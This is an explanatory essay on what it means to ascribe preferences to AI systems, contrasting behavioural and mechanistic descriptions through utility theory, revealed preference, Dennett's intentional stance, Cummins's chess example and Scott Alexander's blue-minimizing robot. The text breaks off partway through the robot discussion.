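# What it means to say an AI system has a preference: describing behaviour and describing mechanism

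## What a preference is, and two ways to describe a system

A user notices that a program keeps its replies to a sentence or two, even when there is plenty to say, and remarks that the program prefers short answers. This could mean two things. It could describe the program's behaviour, meaning that it answers people's questions with short replies more often than long ones. Or it could describe the mechanism, meaning that somewhere in the code, or in the weights (the numbers that a neural network acquires in training), there is a state that ranks short replies above long ones and causes the short ones. The first claim can be true without the second, since a cap on the number of words the program can print would produce the same short replies without any such ranking.

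A behavioural description is a statement of what a system does, or would do, in given situations. A mechanistic description is a statement of the internal parts and steps that produce the behaviour. "The program prefers short answers" is an ascription, an observer's claim that a system has a certain preference, goal or belief. People disagree about which of the two kinds of description an ascription belongs to. On one view, a preference is an epistemic abstraction, which is a compressed description that an observer uses to predict and reason about a system, leaving out how the behaviour comes about. Similarly, a sailor can plan a week from a tide table without knowing about the moon's pull, and the table plays no part in causing the tides.

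The opposing view is that a real preference must be an explicit representation, an internal state that stands for something and that the system's own processing uses as such. Philosophers disagree about belief in much the same way. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts representationalist theories, which focus on the internal representations that make up a belief, with dispositionalist theories, which define belief by its correspondence to behaviour. It notes that no theory is generally accepted.

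### Preference relations and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". The word "evaluation" suggests that preferences are mental states, but one can set out the formal apparatus without deciding whether they are.

Suppose the program can answer a question with a sentence (A), a paragraph (B) or a page (C). The basic relation is weak preference, written A ≽ B, meaning "A is at least as good as B". Strict preference, A ≻ B, holds when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A. Indifference holds when both A ≽ B and B ≽ A. The relation is complete if, for any two options, at least one is weakly preferred to the other. It is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C.

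Transitivity makes it possible to test whether the program's choices form a ranking. With three options and no ties, there are eight ways to settle the three pairs. Six of them are rankings, and the other two are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. So if an observer calls the program's choices a ranking, its choice on the next pair could prove the observer wrong. The usual argument that a rational agent should avoid cycles is the money pump, which the encyclopedia illustrates with a stamp collector who will pay 10 cents for each swap that she prefers. She starts with stamp A, pays to exchange it for C, pays again to exchange C for B, and pays a third time to get A back. She ends up with the stamp she started with and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that stamps and money combine into composite goods, and that every preferred swap stays worth some payment however many payments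 the collector has already made. Critics dispute both assumptions. Donald Davidson, a philosopher of mind and action, argued instead that transitivity is part of the meaning of "prefers", as it is part of the meaning of "longer than".

Completeness is harder to check from outside. If every menu an observer tries includes the one-sentence reply, and the program always gives it, the observer learns nothing about how the program ranks a paragraph against a page. The observer can offer just those two, but a program forced to choose will give one of them whether or not it ranks them, so a single answer is weak evidence of a ranking.

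A utility function assigns a number to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. For the ranking A, B, C, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 100, 5 and −7, because only the order matters. Any complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of options has a utility function. If the preferences form a cycle, no utility function exists, because it would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself.

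### What a representation theorem establishes

Utility numbers carry more information when the options involve chance. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered choices among lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). They imposed four conditions on preferences, starting with completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if one lottery ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never reverses their order. If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility (the average of the utilities, weighted by probability) is at least as high.

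The result assumes little about the chooser, as the way the numbers are derived shows. The observer arbitrarily sets u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then offers the program a choice between a paragraph for certain and a gamble that yields a sentence with probability p and a page otherwise. The observer varies p until the program's choices show indifference. If that happens at p = 0.6, then u(B) = 0.6. The observer can now predict choices the program has not yet faced. An even chance of a paragraph or a page has expected utility 0.3, and a 40 per cent chance of a sentence with a page otherwise has expected utility 0.4, so the program should choose the second gamble.

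At no point did the program have to calculate anything of the kind. The proof runs from choices to numbers, and it contains no premise about how the chooser arrives at its choices. It was the observer who computed the 0.6. What the theorem licenses is the statement that the agent chooses *as if* it maximised expected utility, and any procedure whatever that yields choices of the right pattern will satisfy it. (Critics add that with enough freedom in describing the outcomes even a robot that does nothing but twitch will qualify, which is a separate complaint.)

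Another reason not to look for the number 0.6 inside the system is that a utility function of this kind is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, as Dietrich and List (2016) point out in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. Multiplying every value by the same positive number and adding a constant leaves the predictions unchanged, so the values 1, 0.6 and 0 can become 30, 22 and 10. They say most economists would think the question of which function is right has no answer.

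Economists use this construction to predict choices they have not observed. As Beck (2024) describes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, they estimate a utility function from choices on menus for which they have data, then maximise it to predict choices on other menus. AI researchers adopted the method, and according to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, it underlies both inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's comparisons between outputs. Because people are inconsistent, these researchers usually use a noisy model, in which the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]). At β = 0 choice is random, and as β grows it approaches strict maximisation. If a sentence, a paragraph and a page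 have utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, and β = 5, the probabilities are about 88 per cent for the sentence, 12 per cent for the paragraph and less than 1 per cent for the page. Doubling the utilities and halving β leaves these percentages unchanged, so choices alone cannot distinguish a strong preference acted on carelessly from a weak one acted on carefully.

### Three stances towards one machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of how an observer ascribes preferences to a system in order to predict its behaviour. He distinguished three strategies, which can be illustrated with a robot vacuum cleaner. An observer taking the physical stance predicts its movements from the laws of physics and its material state, such as the battery voltage, the current through the motors and the friction on the carpet. This could in principle predict every movement, but nobody could do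 the calculations in practice. An observer taking the design stance assumes that the machine works as its makers intended, and predicts that it will drive back to its dock when the charge falls below a set level. An observer taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent that wants to recharge, believes the dock is in the hall, and will do what makes sense given that desire and belief. If the owner moved the dock to the kitchen while the machine was off, this observer could predict, without reading the manual, that it will try the hall first.

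When the intentional stance fails, an observer falls back to the design stance, and when that fails, to the physical stance. If dirt covers a sensor and the machine circles in the middle of the room, talking about what it wants doesn't help, and the owner has to think about what the sensor is for. If a cell in the battery has cracked, knowing the design doesn't help either, and the owner has to consider the battery's physical state. The intentional stance is also useful only when it adds to what we can predict. Saying that a brick wants to stay where it is predicts nothing more than saying that it stays there.

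Two papers draw nearly opposite conclusions about what success with Daniel Dennett's intentional stance proves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the stance as a pragmatic strategy that assumes nothing about what the system really is, and adds that when people attribute mental states to computers, the attributions can come from their own habits of interpretation. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining it, that is at least good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent.

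How useful the stance is depends on the observer, though. The vacuum cleaner's owner finds it indispensable, while the engineer who wrote the navigation code can do without it, even though the machine is the same. The stance's success does show that the behaviour has a pattern stable enough to carry over to new situations, but it doesn't show what sustains that pattern. *Can AI systems have free will?* argues that even if training only reduces a loss function (a measure of error), with no reference to belief or truth, some internal states could come to play the role of beliefs as a by-product. Whether this has happened in a given system is largely a matter for investigation.

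People also ascribe preferences in order to satisfy them, not only to predict behaviour. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* observes that Dennett in effect splits an object into a preference and a degree of rationality to predict what it will do, whereas people who want to satisfy someone's preferences make the same split to learn what those preferences are. An error that hardly affects a prediction may matter a good deal when trying to satisfy the preferences.

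### The dispute in economics

Economists have argued over the same issue for most of a century, with human beings as the system. Nineteenth-century economists took utility to be a quantity of pleasure, and preference followed from it: a person preferred whatever yielded more. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells the history, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure on such a scale and that economists should confine themselves to rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", so that choice would define preference and mental states would fall away altogether. This is the origin of revealed preference, a preference read off from the choices that an agent actually makes. (Researchers on language models now contrast it with stated preference, read off from what a model reports that it would choose.)

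The economists in this programme set out to abolish utility but ended up with better tools for deriving it. Beck recounts that in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker found restrictions on choice behaviour that matched everything the theory of ordinal utility implied about demand, and that in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices.

Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005) is a combative modern statement of the behaviourist position. Dietrich and List read it as making three claims: that economic theories should be tested only against choice behaviour, that a theory's content consists solely in its implications for choice, and that a theory should represent choice, ideally as the maximisation of some objective function. A commentator at Econlib (2006) was unpersuaded by much of the essay but thought its best parts rested on a sensible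 observation, that results in one field cannot contradict results in another if the two are about different things. If "preference" in economics means a pattern of choice, a brain scan cannot refute an economist's claim about preferences.

A better argument for the behavioural reading, to my mind the reader's likeliest point of sympathy, concerns generality.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, notes that people choose by habit, impulse, duty and calculation, and that researchers have fruitfully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons, whose psychology is presumably quite different from ours. A theory that treats the causes of choice as a black box can describe all of these choices in the same way, if they are consistent.

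Others take preferences to be mental states. Thoma's representative example is the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who holds that to prefer one option to another is to judge it better, all relevant things considered. People who hold this kind of view often raise two objections to behaviourism, both of which Beck sets out. The first is that choices reveal preferences only to someone who also knows what the chooser believes. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream, an observer who infers a preference for wasabi will predict badly at the next meal. The second is that behaviourism leaves preferences unable to cause choices. If preferring the vegetarian dish just is choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" amounts to "she chose it because she chose it".

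Dietrich and List offer a more general argument. Physicists accept electrons, which nobody observes directly, because their best theories require them. The best theories of economic choice likewise require relations and functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs, so economists should accept these as real, at least provisionally, unless they doubt the theories.

An example from Amartya Sen shows why the difference between describing behaviour and describing mechanism matters in practice. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the same guest takes the small one. No ranking of apples fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or acting on elaborate preferences that depend on the setting as well as the apple, and both choices fit each explanation. A behaviourist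 can reply that these explanations differ only in the further choices they predict, such as what the guest does when the host leaves the room. That is true, but the idea of observing the guest without the host came from a hypothesis about motive.

In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2020) concedes a limited mentalism, on which economists must describe the options as the agent understands them. Sam then chose what he took to be avocado, so the wasabi puzzle disappears, but preference is still a matter of choice. In her 2021 paper, she argues against treating the model's preferences as mental attitudes. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both days into one consistent ranking, a modeller has to rank options such as "coffee, on a day with no meeting, with enough left for the flatmate". Hardly anyone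 has a mental attitude towards each such bundle. The attitudes that do explain her conduct, a liking for the taste of coffee and a wish for steady nerves, are much coarser and do not appear in the model. The model's preferences are therefore best treated as summaries of choice, from which one may infer the coarser attitudes.

Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the charge of circularity by arguing that an explanation need not cite causes and can instead show that many choices fit one pattern. Beck is unconvinced by the revival. He argues that the advantages of the black box are equally available to functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of.

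Functionalism complicates any simple opposition between behaviour and mechanism. Thoma distinguishes functionalists such as Dietrich and List, for whom a robust decision-theoretic model of an agent's choices can be enough to ascribe the mental state, from mentalists, who expect the theory to track a process that one could trace independently, through introspection or brain data. A functionalist could therefore ascribe a preference for short answers to software without examining the program, whereas a mentalist would need to examine it. Thoma's reading is a better starting point for a machine whose workings are unknown because it assumes less, permitting the ascription and the forecasts while leaving the mechanism open. Those forecasts have limits, however, as Sen's example of the guest shows.

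### Three things called a utility function

Much confusion about AI systems comes from using "utility function" for different things. It can mean a component in the code. For example, a program might draft several replies, use a routine to score each one for brevity, and print the one with the highest score. An engineer can find that routine and reverse the sign of the score, so that the program prints the longest draft instead.

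A preference can also be a property spread through the system. A neural network trained on examples of terse writing may favour short replies just as reliably, even though no part of it scores length. The tendency has causes in the network, but they may be so entangled with everything else the network does that nobody can remove the tendency alone. The reward function that engineers use in training is different again, because it sits outside the finished system, which need not contain a copy of it.

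A utility function can also be an observer's description, such as the numbers 1, 0.6 and 0 that somebody fitted to the record. In this sense both programs may have the same utility function, and so may the one with the cap on its word count, as long as the observer only reads replies. The observer can use a different test to tell them apart, giving each program two finished texts by another writer, one short and one long, and asking it to pick one to pass on. The program with the scoring routine will pick the short text if its makers connect the routine to the new task. The cap gives no reason to expect one choice over the other.

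## A chess program that brings its queen out early

In the 1970s the designer of a chess-playing program complained to Daniel Dennett about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Dennett (1978) retells the conversation in *Brainstorms* because the remark was good advice for anyone about to play that program. Bringing the queen out in the first few moves gives the opponent something to attack. When a knight or a bishop threatens it, the queen has to retreat, because it is the strongest piece and hardly any player would trade it for either. The opponent has then brought a new piece into play, while the program has moved its queen twice. The designer added that one could usually count on chasing that queen around the board.

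Dennett noted that the program held many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". In philosophers' terms, the program contained no token of that thought, meaning no actual occurrence of it as a symbol or sentence, such as a line in memory. Dennett considered the tendency to bring the queen out early an emergent property of the program's computations, and saw nothing mysterious in it. He didn't name the program or print any of its code, so his account doesn't show how the tendency came about.

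The philosopher Robert Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways a chess program could come to bring its queen out early. In the first, his imaginary program, CHESS, has a rule that sets up the goal of deploying the highest-rated piece whenever a certain condition holds. The rule doesn't mention the queen, but if the condition usually holds early in the game, when the queen has the highest rating, the running program will keep building the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN. Somebody could find this goal by inspecting the program's memory during a game, but not by reading only its source code. Cummins thinks it all too likely that the real program worked this way, because programmers easily produce such effects by accident. He sets the case aside as boring, though, because the program still represents the goal explicitly when it runs.

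### Information without a token

Suppose CHESS never builds that goal. The designer's remark could still mean that CHESS behaves as if it had the goal. It could also mean that the system contains, in a sense that helps explain its play, the information that the queen should come out early, even though no symbol represents it. Cummins finds this second reading more interesting. He calls such information "inexplicit" and allows that it may be false.

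Such information can lie in the flow of control, the order in which a program carries out its steps. Cummins gives the example of a program that finds faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, its state carries the information that the power supply is fine. The program doesn't need to record this, because it couldn't have reached that step otherwise.

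CHESS could bring its queen out early for a similar reason. Suppose it checks its pieces in order of value, starting with the least valuable, and moves on to a more valuable piece only if it has found no acceptable move with a less valuable one. The programmer may have chosen this order to avoid moving the queen early. But the routine that scores moves gives a lot of weight to aggressiveness, which suits the later parts of the game. Suppose a move needs 10 points to be acceptable, a quiet knight move in the opening scores 6, and a queen move threatening a pawn scores 11. CHESS rejects the pawn and knight moves, eventually reaches the queen, and brings it out on the third or fourth move.

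An engineer could fix this by lowering the threshold to 5 points for the first ten moves, without changing anything that concerns the queen. The designer's remark is wrong about what the program is biased towards. CHESS applies a standard of aggressiveness that lower-value pieces rarely meet in the opening. If a knight can attack something at once, the program will move the knight, though a player relying on the remark would expect it to move the queen.

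The information can also lie partly in the environment. Cummins imagines written directions to his house that consist only of left turns, right turns and counts of intersections and houses. Nobody could work out his address from the text alone, but anyone who follows the directions on the ground, or on a detailed map, reaches a definite place. Given the terrain, the directions do carry information about where he lives, and they would be wrong if following them led to the bus depot.

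In chess, the opponent's play takes the place of the terrain. Suppose CHESS uses rather poor tactics to gain early control of the centre. Good opponents frustrate them, and very good ones create positions in which CHESS can protect its knights only by bringing out the queen. Changing the opponent is enough to change the behaviour, because a beginner may let the tactics succeed, and then the queen stays where it is. Cummins says that neither the programmer nor the machine thinks the queen should come out early, and that if anybody has that goal, it is the opponent. The flaw is still in the program, in the way that the address is in the directions. The designer who made the remark may have been describing an effect that his or her own program helped to produce.

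A line in the program that reads IF IT IS EARLY IN THE GAME THEN DEPLOY THE QUEEN would produce the same play more directly. Deleting the line would end the behaviour, but while it remains, the designer's remark will predict well against both weak and strong opponents. Even here, Cummins thinks it is wrong to say that CHESS believes it should deploy its queen early. In his view, the programmer held that belief, and CHESS executes the instruction without representing it. He compares this to a rubber band, which stretches when somebody pulls it but has no rule about stretching.

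### Executing a rule and believing it

The instruction is represented in the program's file on disk, but Cummins argues that the file is a representation for a different system, the interpreter, which reads the lines and makes the computer carry them out. CHESS has no access to the file. If engineers built CHESS directly into circuits, it would play exactly as before without any file.

Cummins contrasts the queen instruction with one that has CHESS update its record of the position whenever the opponent has moved. Executing that instruction creates a representation of where the pieces stand, which CHESS then uses to choose its moves, so the program does have something like beliefs about the board. For Cummins, the main necessary conditions for knowledge or belief are that a representation exists in the system, is available as a premise in reasoning, and is subject to assessment in the light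 of evidence. The record of the position meets these conditions, at least if CHESS can learn, but the queen instruction doesn't.

A second imaginary program, FIXIT, which diagnoses faults in household appliances, makes the difference easier to see. Most people know that an appliance won't start unless it is plugged in. When the toaster fails, they infer from this that they should check the plug. An expert skips the reasoning and follows the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, check the plug." A system that works from the fact will be slower than one that works from the rule, and it will make different mistakes. It can also use the fact for other purposes, such as inferring that unplugging a blender will keep it from starting while someone cleans it. The expert's rule doesn't support that inference because it applies only to appliances that won't start.

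If the expert's rule is an item in memory that FIXIT consults, Cummins accepts that FIXIT knows what to do, though it doesn't know the fact that most people start from. If the rule is only an instruction that FIXIT executes, FIXIT doesn't know it. Some would call this procedural knowledge, like that of a cyclist who knows how to balance but can't state how. Cummins replies that nobody says a rubber band knows how to stretch, and that in both cases the instructions are unavailable for reasoning and evaluation. Even if CHESS lost a hundred games by bringing its queen out early, the line of code that makes it do so would stay the same.

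Cummins still thinks inexplicit information is important. He complains that cognitive scientists had focused on what a system represents, when a system comes to represent anything only by executing instructions. He also thinks we can rightly describe a system by information it doesn't represent, as long as we don't call that description an account of what it believes.

### Does the condition suit preferences?

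Cummins wrote about belief, and the designer used the word "thinks". A preference is a different kind of attitude, and Cummins's conditions fit it less well.

The requirement that evidence can bear on a preference suits only preferences that depend on a belief about what leads to what. Someone who likes tea better than coffee hasn't made a claim that evidence could refute. But a player who prefers to bring the queen out early because it seems to win games ought to give up that preference after enough defeats, and a program that never does so lacks something the player has. If a program simply ranked positions with the queen out above positions with the queen at home, whatever the result of the game, a hundred defeats would be no reason for it to change.

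Availability as a premise also needs adjusting. A preference affects reasoning by determining which of the available facts matter for action. In the starting position, the queen can't move because its own side's pieces block it. A player who wanted the queen out would move the king's pawn to open a path. An instruction that selects a queen move whenever one is legal wouldn't prompt that pawn move, so the queen would stay where it was until a pawn moved for some other reason.

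An observer could also test how much material the program will give up to bring its queen out early. If CHESS does so even when this loses a pawn, but not when it loses a knight, then it ranks an early queen somewhere between the two. The program with the aggressive scoring would behave differently, since what it gave up would depend on the threats a move creates, whichever piece makes them. Both tests concern what the program does, and an observer can run them without seeing any code. So Cummins gives a good reason for denying that CHESS believes it should bring out its queen, but whether it prefers to do so remains open.

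Chandler (2000) takes a related view in *On Being Inexplicit*. He thinks the designer's remark makes more sense as the ascription of a tacit desire, which he defines by function. An organism tacitly desires an outcome if it has a trait whose function is to bring that outcome about, and no internal state whose function is to trigger the trait. One of his examples is a predatory fungus that forms a loop and strangles a roundworm when the worm rubs against it. The fungus needs some internal signal that the worm is there, but nothing inside it represents the goal of eating. The definition also excludes absurd cases. Planets move according to Kepler's laws, but they neither want nor believe anything, because their motion has no function.

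Chandler's definition by function works less well for the queen. He assumes that the designers built the program to move its queen early, and he cites Cummins's story about aggressive scoring to show how this could happen. In that story, however, early queen moves are a side effect of a scoring routine meant for later in the game, and the order in which CHESS considers its pieces might even have served to prevent them, so they are a malfunction, if anything. By Chandler's definition, only the program with the explicit instruction would have the desire, because its author wrote that instruction to bring the queen out early. A definition by function also makes ascribing a desire depend on the program's history, which an opponent doesn't need to know to predict its next move.

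### Fodor's demand for an inner sentence

The example of the queen comes near the end of "A Cure for the Common Code?", Dennett's review of *The Language of Thought* (1975) by Jerry Fodor, a philosopher and psychologist at MIT. Fodor held that thinking is computation over sentences in an innate inner code, which has its own vocabulary and grammar. On his view, to have a belief or a desire is to stand in some computational relation to one of these sentences.

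Fodor applied this to preferences. In the model of action that Dennett quotes, an agent considers which behaviours are open to it, works out the probable consequences of each, and ranks those consequences by preference. The ranking and the probabilities together determine its choice. Since the agent computes all this, it must have some way of representing the options to itself. As Fodor put it, "No representations, no computations. No computations, no model." On this reading, decision theory, which economists use to summarise choices, describes steps that take place in the head.

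Fodor, whose slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", knew that people ascribe attitudes more freely than this. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), as Chandler reports, he compared "belief" and "desire" to "water". People once called all sorts of liquids "water", and chemistry then showed that H2O made the useful ones useful. Likewise, for Fodor, the core cases of belief and desire are those in which an internal state has the right content and causes the behaviour. Other cases are derivative, and ascribing a belief or desire in those cases may be handy but explains nothing.

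A serious argument supports the slogan. People often have reasons they don't act on, so explaining an action by a reason requires some connection between the two. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that causation was the only account anyone had offered of that connection. If CHESS has no state with the content "get the queen out early", it is hard to see how such a preference could cause its moves.

Fodor also cited experimental evidence. People find it easier to take the spades out of a pack of cards than to leave in all the cards that are not spades, although the two instructions have the same result. If the wording of a task affects performance, something inside the person seems to have a form as well as a content. Dennett accepts that such results show there really is something that functions rather like a representation, but he doubts that they extend to simpler creatures. A fish keeps to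 its proper depth by a series of diminishing corrections, but a diving bell does the same, and few people would say that it computes.

His most general objection is that people have far more attitudes than they could have inner sentences. Readers of his essay already believed that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, but probably none of them had ever formulated the thought. The same is true of preferences: most people would rather spend a week in Lisbon than in a disused coal mine, but have never compared the two. Fodor can deal with examples like these. According to Chandler, he conceded that people have such beliefs in the sense that they are disposed to form them when the question arises, and denied only that these beliefs explain behaviour before they are formed. The chess program's preference is harder for him, because the early queen moves recur in game after game, and the ascription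 accounts for them without CHESS ever deriving the corresponding sentence.

Dennett thinks Fodor has mistaken one kind of question for another. Someone would make a similar mistake if they took a bank statement to be a record of coins moving between labelled boxes in a vault, and explained an overdraft by a theory of anti-dollars. Mechanical processes do take place inside the bank, but they aren't what makes the account overdrawn. In Dennett's view, something represents because of its function in the system, and many structures could perform the same function. If hamsters made decisions that fit the rules of probability theory, he would not expect to find formulas of probability theory in their brains.

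Dennett calls the inner code an interesting empirical claim that is "not entirely implausible", and he does not claim to have refuted it. He also grants that not just any structure will do, since a brain as uniform as jelly couldn't think. He and Fodor are closer here than their rhetoric suggests, because both allow that there may be sentences in the head. But Fodor needs to find them before he will accept that an ascription explains anything, whereas Dennett would accept a well-supported ascription whatever was found there.

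### Patterns that allow prediction

If an inner sentence doesn't determine whether an ascription is true, something else must, or any ascription would be as good as any other. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed that it depends on whether there is a pattern in the behaviour, and he took a test for patterns from the mathematics of randomness. A series of data contains a pattern if some description of it is shorter than the series itself, whether or not anyone has found that description. Otherwise, the series is random.

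He illustrates the test with pictures of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety. The same process printed them all, alternating ten black dots with ten white in each row to make five black bars, and adding varying amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, one can describe the bars in a few words and list the exceptions, at ten bits for each position, which takes about 90 bits plus a little more for the bars. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a list of the 225 exceptions would be longer than the original, but a better code could still send the picture in about 730 bits, because 900 × (−0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75) ≈ 730. The bars are therefore still a real pattern. When half the dots are wrong, no code that starts from the bars saves anything, so the pattern is no longer in the data, even though the same process made the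 picture.

To apply the test to the queen, suppose somebody records whether CHESS had its queen out by the eighth move in each of a hundred games. A plain list takes 100 bits. If the queen was out in ninety of the games, an efficient code needs about 47. The designer's remark therefore describes a real pattern, and a gambler who relied on it would make money, as Dennett likes to put it.

But compression by itself only shows that there is a regularity. If CHESS left its rook's pawns on their starting squares in ninety games out of a hundred, that pattern would allow the same compression, but nobody would say it had a view about rook's pawns. The remark about the queen sounds natural because it adds an exception to a broader ascription. An observer expects CHESS to try to win, and so predicts that it will play the best move it can find, except in the opening. *Real Patterns* gives the early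 queen as an example of a personal quirk within a generally coherent set of beliefs and desires.

Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off, to show how much calculation the larger ascription can save. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on keeps its state, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. This rule alone determines what happens on the grid. Mathematicians have proved that one could build a universal computer out of such cells, and a universal computer can play chess. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10 trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. Given enough time, someone who knew only the rule could predict the state of every cell without error. Someone who realised that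 the grid was playing chess could guess the next move in their head, though they might be wrong. Nothing on the grid is hidden, so describing it as a chess player is useful even to someone with full access to the mechanism.

Dennett also answers the worry about causation. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what the sign means to passers-by predicts the crowd better than the colour of the lettering. He says that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power, because changing one thing makes a testable difference to another. This answer suits the program with the queen instruction but is less convincing for the program that fights for the centre. An engineer who looked for something to change in that program would find only bad tactics, and changing the opponent would alter the behaviour just as well.

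The most controversial part of the view is that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, and both be right. Suppose Jones says CHESS likes to have its queen out, and Brown says that it overrates attacking moves. Brown's description gives fewer wrong predictions but takes more work to apply, so Jones may win just as much money by betting more often, provided the extra mistakes don't lose too much. They will disagree about some moves, and each will attribute their own wrong predictions to noise. Dennett holds that in some such cases no deeper fact settles who has described the system's real beliefs.

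A chess program, though, often has something deeper to look at. If CHESS works by aggressive scoring, the weight in its scoring routine corresponds to Brown's account and to nothing in Jones's. Brown can also tell an engineer which number to change. Dennett claims that this kind of indeterminacy is possible when the pattern isn't the outline of some orderly process underneath, and we can find out whether it is only by examining the system. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) offers a stricter test, in which a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can translate the system's states faithfully into the pattern. That would make the pattern depend more on the system and less on which bets an observer finds worthwhile.

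### Whether a chess computer needs the description

On Dennett's account, any system that we can usefully predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it has them by definition. *Can AI systems have free will?* treats even an indispensable ascription as only evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is good evidence that its holder can drive but isn't the ability itself. A useful ascription could then be false, which Dennett's definition seems to rule out.

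The paper itself concludes that there is no need to treat a chess computer as an agent. One can describe the computer as considering the legal moves and choosing the one that its objective function rates highest. One can also describe it as a deterministic system with a rule that takes each position to the next, without mentioning choice or goals. The second description appears to explain the play just as well, and is by some standards simpler. The conclusion would be different for a system so complex that explanations of the second kind were not feasible in practice.

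The paper also gives a test for whether a mental state causes an action. The action must not occur without the state, and it must occur with the state in other, similar circumstances. The instruction to deploy the queen passes, because CHESS brings its queen out early against all sorts of opponents when the line is present and doesn't when it is absent. Cummins would still deny that CHESS represents the instruction. Making the right causal difference and being represented are therefore separate requirements, which Fodor's slogan treats as one. Passing the test also doesn't show that the line of code is a preference, since many lines of code make a difference to what a program does.

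A footnote in the paper gives a reason to doubt the claim that a chess computer can do without the description. If the rule from one position to the next can only be specified by referring to the objective function, then we are still describing the program as choosing the best move. The designer who complained to Dennett also couldn't have used such a rule to prepare for a game, because finding the rule's value for a new position requires running the program. Without a copy of the rival program, an opponent had only its past games to go on.

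## A robot that shoots at blue things, and a game agent that runs past the coin

Anyone who predicts a program's next game only from its past games must assume that the next one will resemble them. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2011) imagined a machine for which this assumption fails. His robot has a camera and a laser on a turret. At each step it moves forward a set distance, sweeps the camera around and computes the average red, green and blue values of the pixels. If the blue value exceeds a threshold, the robot stops, fires its laser at whatever looks blue, and then continues.

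The program does nothing else. Someone watching it might take it for a surgical robot that destroys cancer cells marked with blue dye, or a weapon against terrorists in blue uniforms. Either way, they would probably say it wants less blue in the world.

### A hologram and a lens

Alexander puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot fires through the hologram and ignores the projector, because grey doesn't meet the threshold. It does the same every time it enters the room. A robot that wanted less blue would destroy the projector, or at least give up on the hologram after a few useless shots.

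He then fits a lens over the camera that inverts colours, so that blue things look yellow and yellow things look blue. A robot that wanted less blue should try to stop anyone from fitting the lens. If it failed to stop them, it should work out what had happened and shoot at things that look yellow. Instead, the robot leaves the person with the lens alone unless they are wearing blue, and afterwards it shoots yellow things and ignores blue ones.

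Alexander considers the possibility that the robot wants less blue but doesn't know about holograms and lenses. He adds a side module with human-level intelligence and teaches it exactly how projectors work. The laser still fires at the hologram, because the code that controls it never consults the module. Commenters on the post objected that he had built two systems, one that thinks and one that shoots, and that the thinking system has no reason to regard the shooting as its own. That seems right, but it doesn't support the claim that the shooting system wants less blue.

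One commenter answered the excuse of ignorance more neatly by comparing this robot with a very dumb one that does minimise blue. The dumb minimiser doesn't need to understand holograms. It fires at one, sees as much blue as before, and stops firing at it.

The description fails even in ordinary surroundings. As another commenter noticed, white, teal and fuchsia objects also have a high blue value, so a robot that checks only this value will shoot at a white wall.

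Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer" and that it isn't maximising or minimising anything. One could say more carefully that it minimises whatever its current visual system registers as blue, except in the case of holograms, but he compares this to overfitting a curve, adding terms to a formula until it passes through every known point, only for it to miss the next one. Some utility function will fit whatever the robot does, so finding one that fits proves little. Whoever commissioned the robot may have wanted less blue, but that purpose was lost when somebody turned it into code. Cummins made a similar point about the instruction to deploy the queen, which the program merely executed while the programmer held the belief behind it.

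### Responding to obstacles

One commenter proposed that an agent with a goal changes its means to suit the circumstances while its end stays much the same, and often prepares the means before it needs them. Someone who wants a cup of tea will boil water in a pan if the kettle is broken, and will buy milk the day before. By this test, the robot has no goal of reducing blue, because it has only one means and keeps using it when it doesn't work.

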